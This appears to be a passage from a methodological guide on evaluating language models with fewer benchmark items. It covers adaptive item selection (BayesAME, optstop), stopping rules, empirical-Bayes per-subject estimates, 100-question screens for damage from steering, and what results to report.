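### Adding questions until the estimate is precise enough

BayesAME, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, determines during the evaluation how many items to run. It groups items on which past models got identical results. For each group, it starts from the past models' average score and assumes the new model will do similarly well on groups with similar past results. After every answer, it updates its estimates for all the groups, then picks the item that should most reduce uncertainty about the full score.

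The evaluation stops when the estimate has moved by no more than a set amount (half a point in the experiments) over the last 30 items and the 95% Bayesian interval is narrower than a width the user chose.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, using an error measure that combines all subset sizes and weights larger ones more heavily. On part of MMLU-Pro, BayesAME's error was 25% lower than that of a plain average over a random subset for models similar to past ones, and 17% lower for stronger models. When answers were scored by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, instead of as right or wrong, the reductions were 53% and 34%.

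For right-or-wrong scores, these results don't fully answer doubts about whether choosing items carefully is worthwhile, though they are presented as doing so. Many MMLU-Pro items had identical past results, and in such cases BayesAME switches to random selection, so the whole gain there came from the estimator. A Bayesian version of AIPW did almost equally well. On GPQA, where active selection was used, it lowered the error by a further 7% for similar models and 5% for stronger ones. The case for choosing items is better with probability scores, which make nearly every item's past results unique.

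An extension that evaluates several related models together may be more useful for steering. It needed fewer items than separate evaluations when the models' results were highly correlated, but did slightly worse when they weren't. Results at neighbouring steering strengths are probably highly correlated, though none of the tests included steered models. The stopping rule also controls the precision of a single score, while a capability claim requires a precise estimate of the difference between two scores.

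The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software needs no past answers. *Knowing When to Stop* describes how it repeatedly fits a hierarchical model and stops the evaluation once the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing. In nine tests, each planned with about 200 items and ten runs per item, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the score by 0.6 points on average. Some of that reduction is probably due to the planned repeat runs, since ten runs of the same item add much less information than ten new items. In a simulation, the software's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so a narrow interval does not guarantee accuracy.

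Stopping early is riskier when the team is testing a claim. If it checks the upper limit after each fifth of the questions and stops as soon as the limit drops below 2 points, a method that truly lowers the score by 2 points will pass about 13% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests, long used in medicine and quality control, prevent this by setting stricter limits at each check. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adapts them to comparisons between language models and doesn't need results from past models.

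### Estimates for single subjects

The team may also want to know the model's score in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If the sample has 27 questions from a subject, the score for that subject has a standard error of nearly 10 points. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) combines each subject's own score with a prediction based on the other subjects.

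The formula is the same as in the simple hierarchical model, except that the prediction replaces the overall average μ. The typical squared error of the predictions, after subtracting the noise in the scores, replaces τ². The result is called an *empirical-Bayes* estimate because that error is estimated from the data. Suppose the model gets 13 of 27 chemistry questions right, or 48%, while the prediction is 64% and such predictions typically miss by 7 points. The chemistry score then gets about a third of the weight, and the estimate is 58.5%. With 500 chemistry questions, the score would get over 90% of the weight.

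Across many datasets, these estimates had 30% lower average squared error than the subjects' own scores. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, and most contained the true value at least 90% of the time. On a set of written-answer tasks from BIG-bench, where most groups were already large, the method made the estimates slightly worse.

As with the hierarchical model, the estimate would understate the damage if steering harmed only chemistry, so the team should also report each subject's score separately.

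### When 100 questions are enough

A 100-item subset works well for detecting large damage. Suppose steering makes a model miss 20% of the questions in a benchmark that it had answered correctly, and corrects its answers on another 4%. The net loss is 16 points, equal to the largest MMLU loss that Herbster and colleagues reported for their fixed-target method. A paired test on 100 random questions will detect this loss about 90% of the time. MMLU was the most sensitive to steering of their three capability tests, so a screen based on either of the others could have missed some of the damage.

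Small subsets also suit a search over many settings. Testing 36 strengths on 100 questions takes 3,600 answers and is enough to discard the strengths that break the model. It can't rank the remaining strengths, which may differ by only a point or two. The final choice needs new questions.

During training, a team can run the same 100 questions on every checkpoint to catch a collapse or a steady decline. A fall of a few points between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline. Choosing the questions randomly or adaptively is safer, since Hofmann and colleagues found that tinyBenchmarks scores fluctuated more between checkpoints than plain averages over random items.

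### What to print

The four counts in the team's results table are the most useful figures a paper can add. A reader can use them to calculate both scores and the standard error of the difference, run McNemar's test, and apply a different margin. If space is short, the counts of lost answers, gained answers and total questions are enough for the test. Miller recommends reporting the difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.77 for the team. When questions share a passage or template, the paper should also give the number of clusters.

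Readers also need to know how the team chose the questions, how many settings it tried and on which questions, when it set the margin, and how many answers the software couldn't read. For a subset built with IRT, the paper should name the estimator.

The best addition is a file with one row per question, containing the question's identifier and, for each version of the model, the full text of the answer and its result. Others can then correct for clusters, apply another marking rule, or check whether the losses fall in one subject. Bhandari and Wade found that their software had misread some GSM8K answers, and corrected the results by rescoring every answer with one new rule. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that runs their tests on the item-level output of the LM Evaluation Harness, so a team that already uses the harness can produce the paired results with little extra work.
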